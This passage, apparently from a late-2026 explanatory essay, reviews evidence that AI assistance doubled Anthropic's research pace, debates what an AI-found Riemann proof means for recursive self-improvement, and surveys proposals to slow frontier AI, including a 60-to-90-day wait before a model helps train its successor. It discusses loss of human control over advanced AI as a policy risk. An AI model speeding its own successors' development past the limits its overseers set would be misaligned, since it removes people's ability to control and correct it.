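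Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to verify, but said that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other companies how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, though Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping such methods secret.

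The result surprised several close observers. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy. Two weeks after the assessment, METR reported on publicly available models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure.

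A doubled pace does not show that progress will keep accelerating on its own. AI assistance could raise the pace once without making it rise further, as the tenfold increase in researchers does in Jones's formula. Anthropic's staff and computing also kept growing during the year, so nobody has seen what the feedback loop would do without that growth.

### Whether the Riemann proof is a sign of faster AI progress

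People disagreed about what Alpöge's proof, announced two weeks after METR's report, meant for AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That isn't weapons-grade, but the same process could enrich it to 90%.

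*Understanding AI* raises the possibility that AI systems' ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. They might then solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. AI progress could still speed up in that case, because much of the work of improving AI models is coding and mathematical optimisation.

Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The narrow capabilities could accelerate without the broad ones. Breakthroughs would then come rapidly in mathematics, software and perhaps computational chemistry, but progress would be slow wherever results are harder to check. This pattern fits the evidence in the seven cases fairly well.

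Yudkowsky's claim has some support outside pure mathematics. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic reported in October that Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits for eight tasks, using feedback from an automated evaluator and no human input between rounds. In some cases the circuits were at least ten times better than published ones. But quantum circuits are still mathematical objects that a program can score quickly.

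Some ideas are much faster and less expensive to test than others. Lean's kernel can accept or reject a proof within minutes. A new training method may do well on a small model but fail on a large one, and testing it on the large one can take weeks and cost millions of dollars. Agents therefore get far fewer attempts at improving a large model than at proving a theorem. Some machine-learning research has no clear test, and Kirgis and colleagues found that agents were weak at it.

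Several observations could settle the dispute. If Yudkowsky is right, AI companies should keep speeding up even when their computing grows no faster, and the gains should appear in large training runs as well as small experiments. If the sceptics are right, scores on easily checked tasks should rise faster than performance on work that people have to judge. The most direct test would be for a company to give randomly chosen teams more AI assistance or more computing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest two tests that only the companies can run. One is a version of this experiment. In the other, which is cheaper, managers estimate how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers or twice the computing.

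### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which has 1,386 signatures. It asks the US government to support an international effort to create the means to slow AI development, since competition makes every company and country reluctant to slow down alone. It does not yet ask anyone to slow down.

Amodei went further in September, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he wanted every leading AI company to accept embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries to agree on common limits, and governments to seek an agreement with China. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not.

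On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would apply only to the companies with the most advanced models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists its main elements. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a release or a training run. Evaluators would get permanent access, as bank supervisors do. An agency would also set capability thresholds that a company could cross only with matching safety improvements, but Amodei gives no values for them.

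Amodei's most specific proposal is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, except for safety work. He compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the delay to move staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues.

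A waiting period lengthens the delay in the loop but doesn't weaken the loop. Research would also continue with the previous model during the wait. The three unreleased models that METR describes finished training between July and October, one or two months apart. At that pace, a wait of 60 to 90 days would often prevent a model from helping to develop the next one, while a 14-day wait would leave it plenty of time.

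Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate. He supposes that self-improvement might need only six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days. Even the wait that Amodei wants Congress to require would add only 12 to 18 months over that period.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) also considers the plan too weak. He works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and thinks making advanced AI safe would take many years of slower progress. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could not slow down for that long without losing its lead. Lifland therefore wants an immediate pause, followed by negotiations with China. Amodei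 thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and believes companies can build it safely.

Who is right depends partly on how long the safety research will take, which nobody knows. If it takes a year or two, Amodei's plan might work even if China doesn't slow down. If it takes much longer, the plan fails by his own figures unless China slows down too.

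Other critics think the proposals already go too far. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also expects rules for large companies to protect them from competition, because they can afford the lawyers and would help write the rules. The exemption for smaller companies partly addresses this concern, but a small company that caught up would face the same rules without the same resources. His point about officials is harder to answer, since a regulator that can stop a training run could also use that power to favour one company or serve political ends.

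A few hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. They want limits on how far AI systems can surpass people, with new safeguards before each step. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had warned a week earlier that "superintelligence is arriving". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

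Congress is more likely to act than before because the Democrats won large victories in the midterm elections and the public has become more worried about AI. An international agreement looks much harder. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert said it could be more difficult than the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties. Inspectors could count missiles, but a company can improve an algorithm without building anything visible by satellite. The companies are also still competing. In September, Google's AI division supported the call to slow down, but Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.
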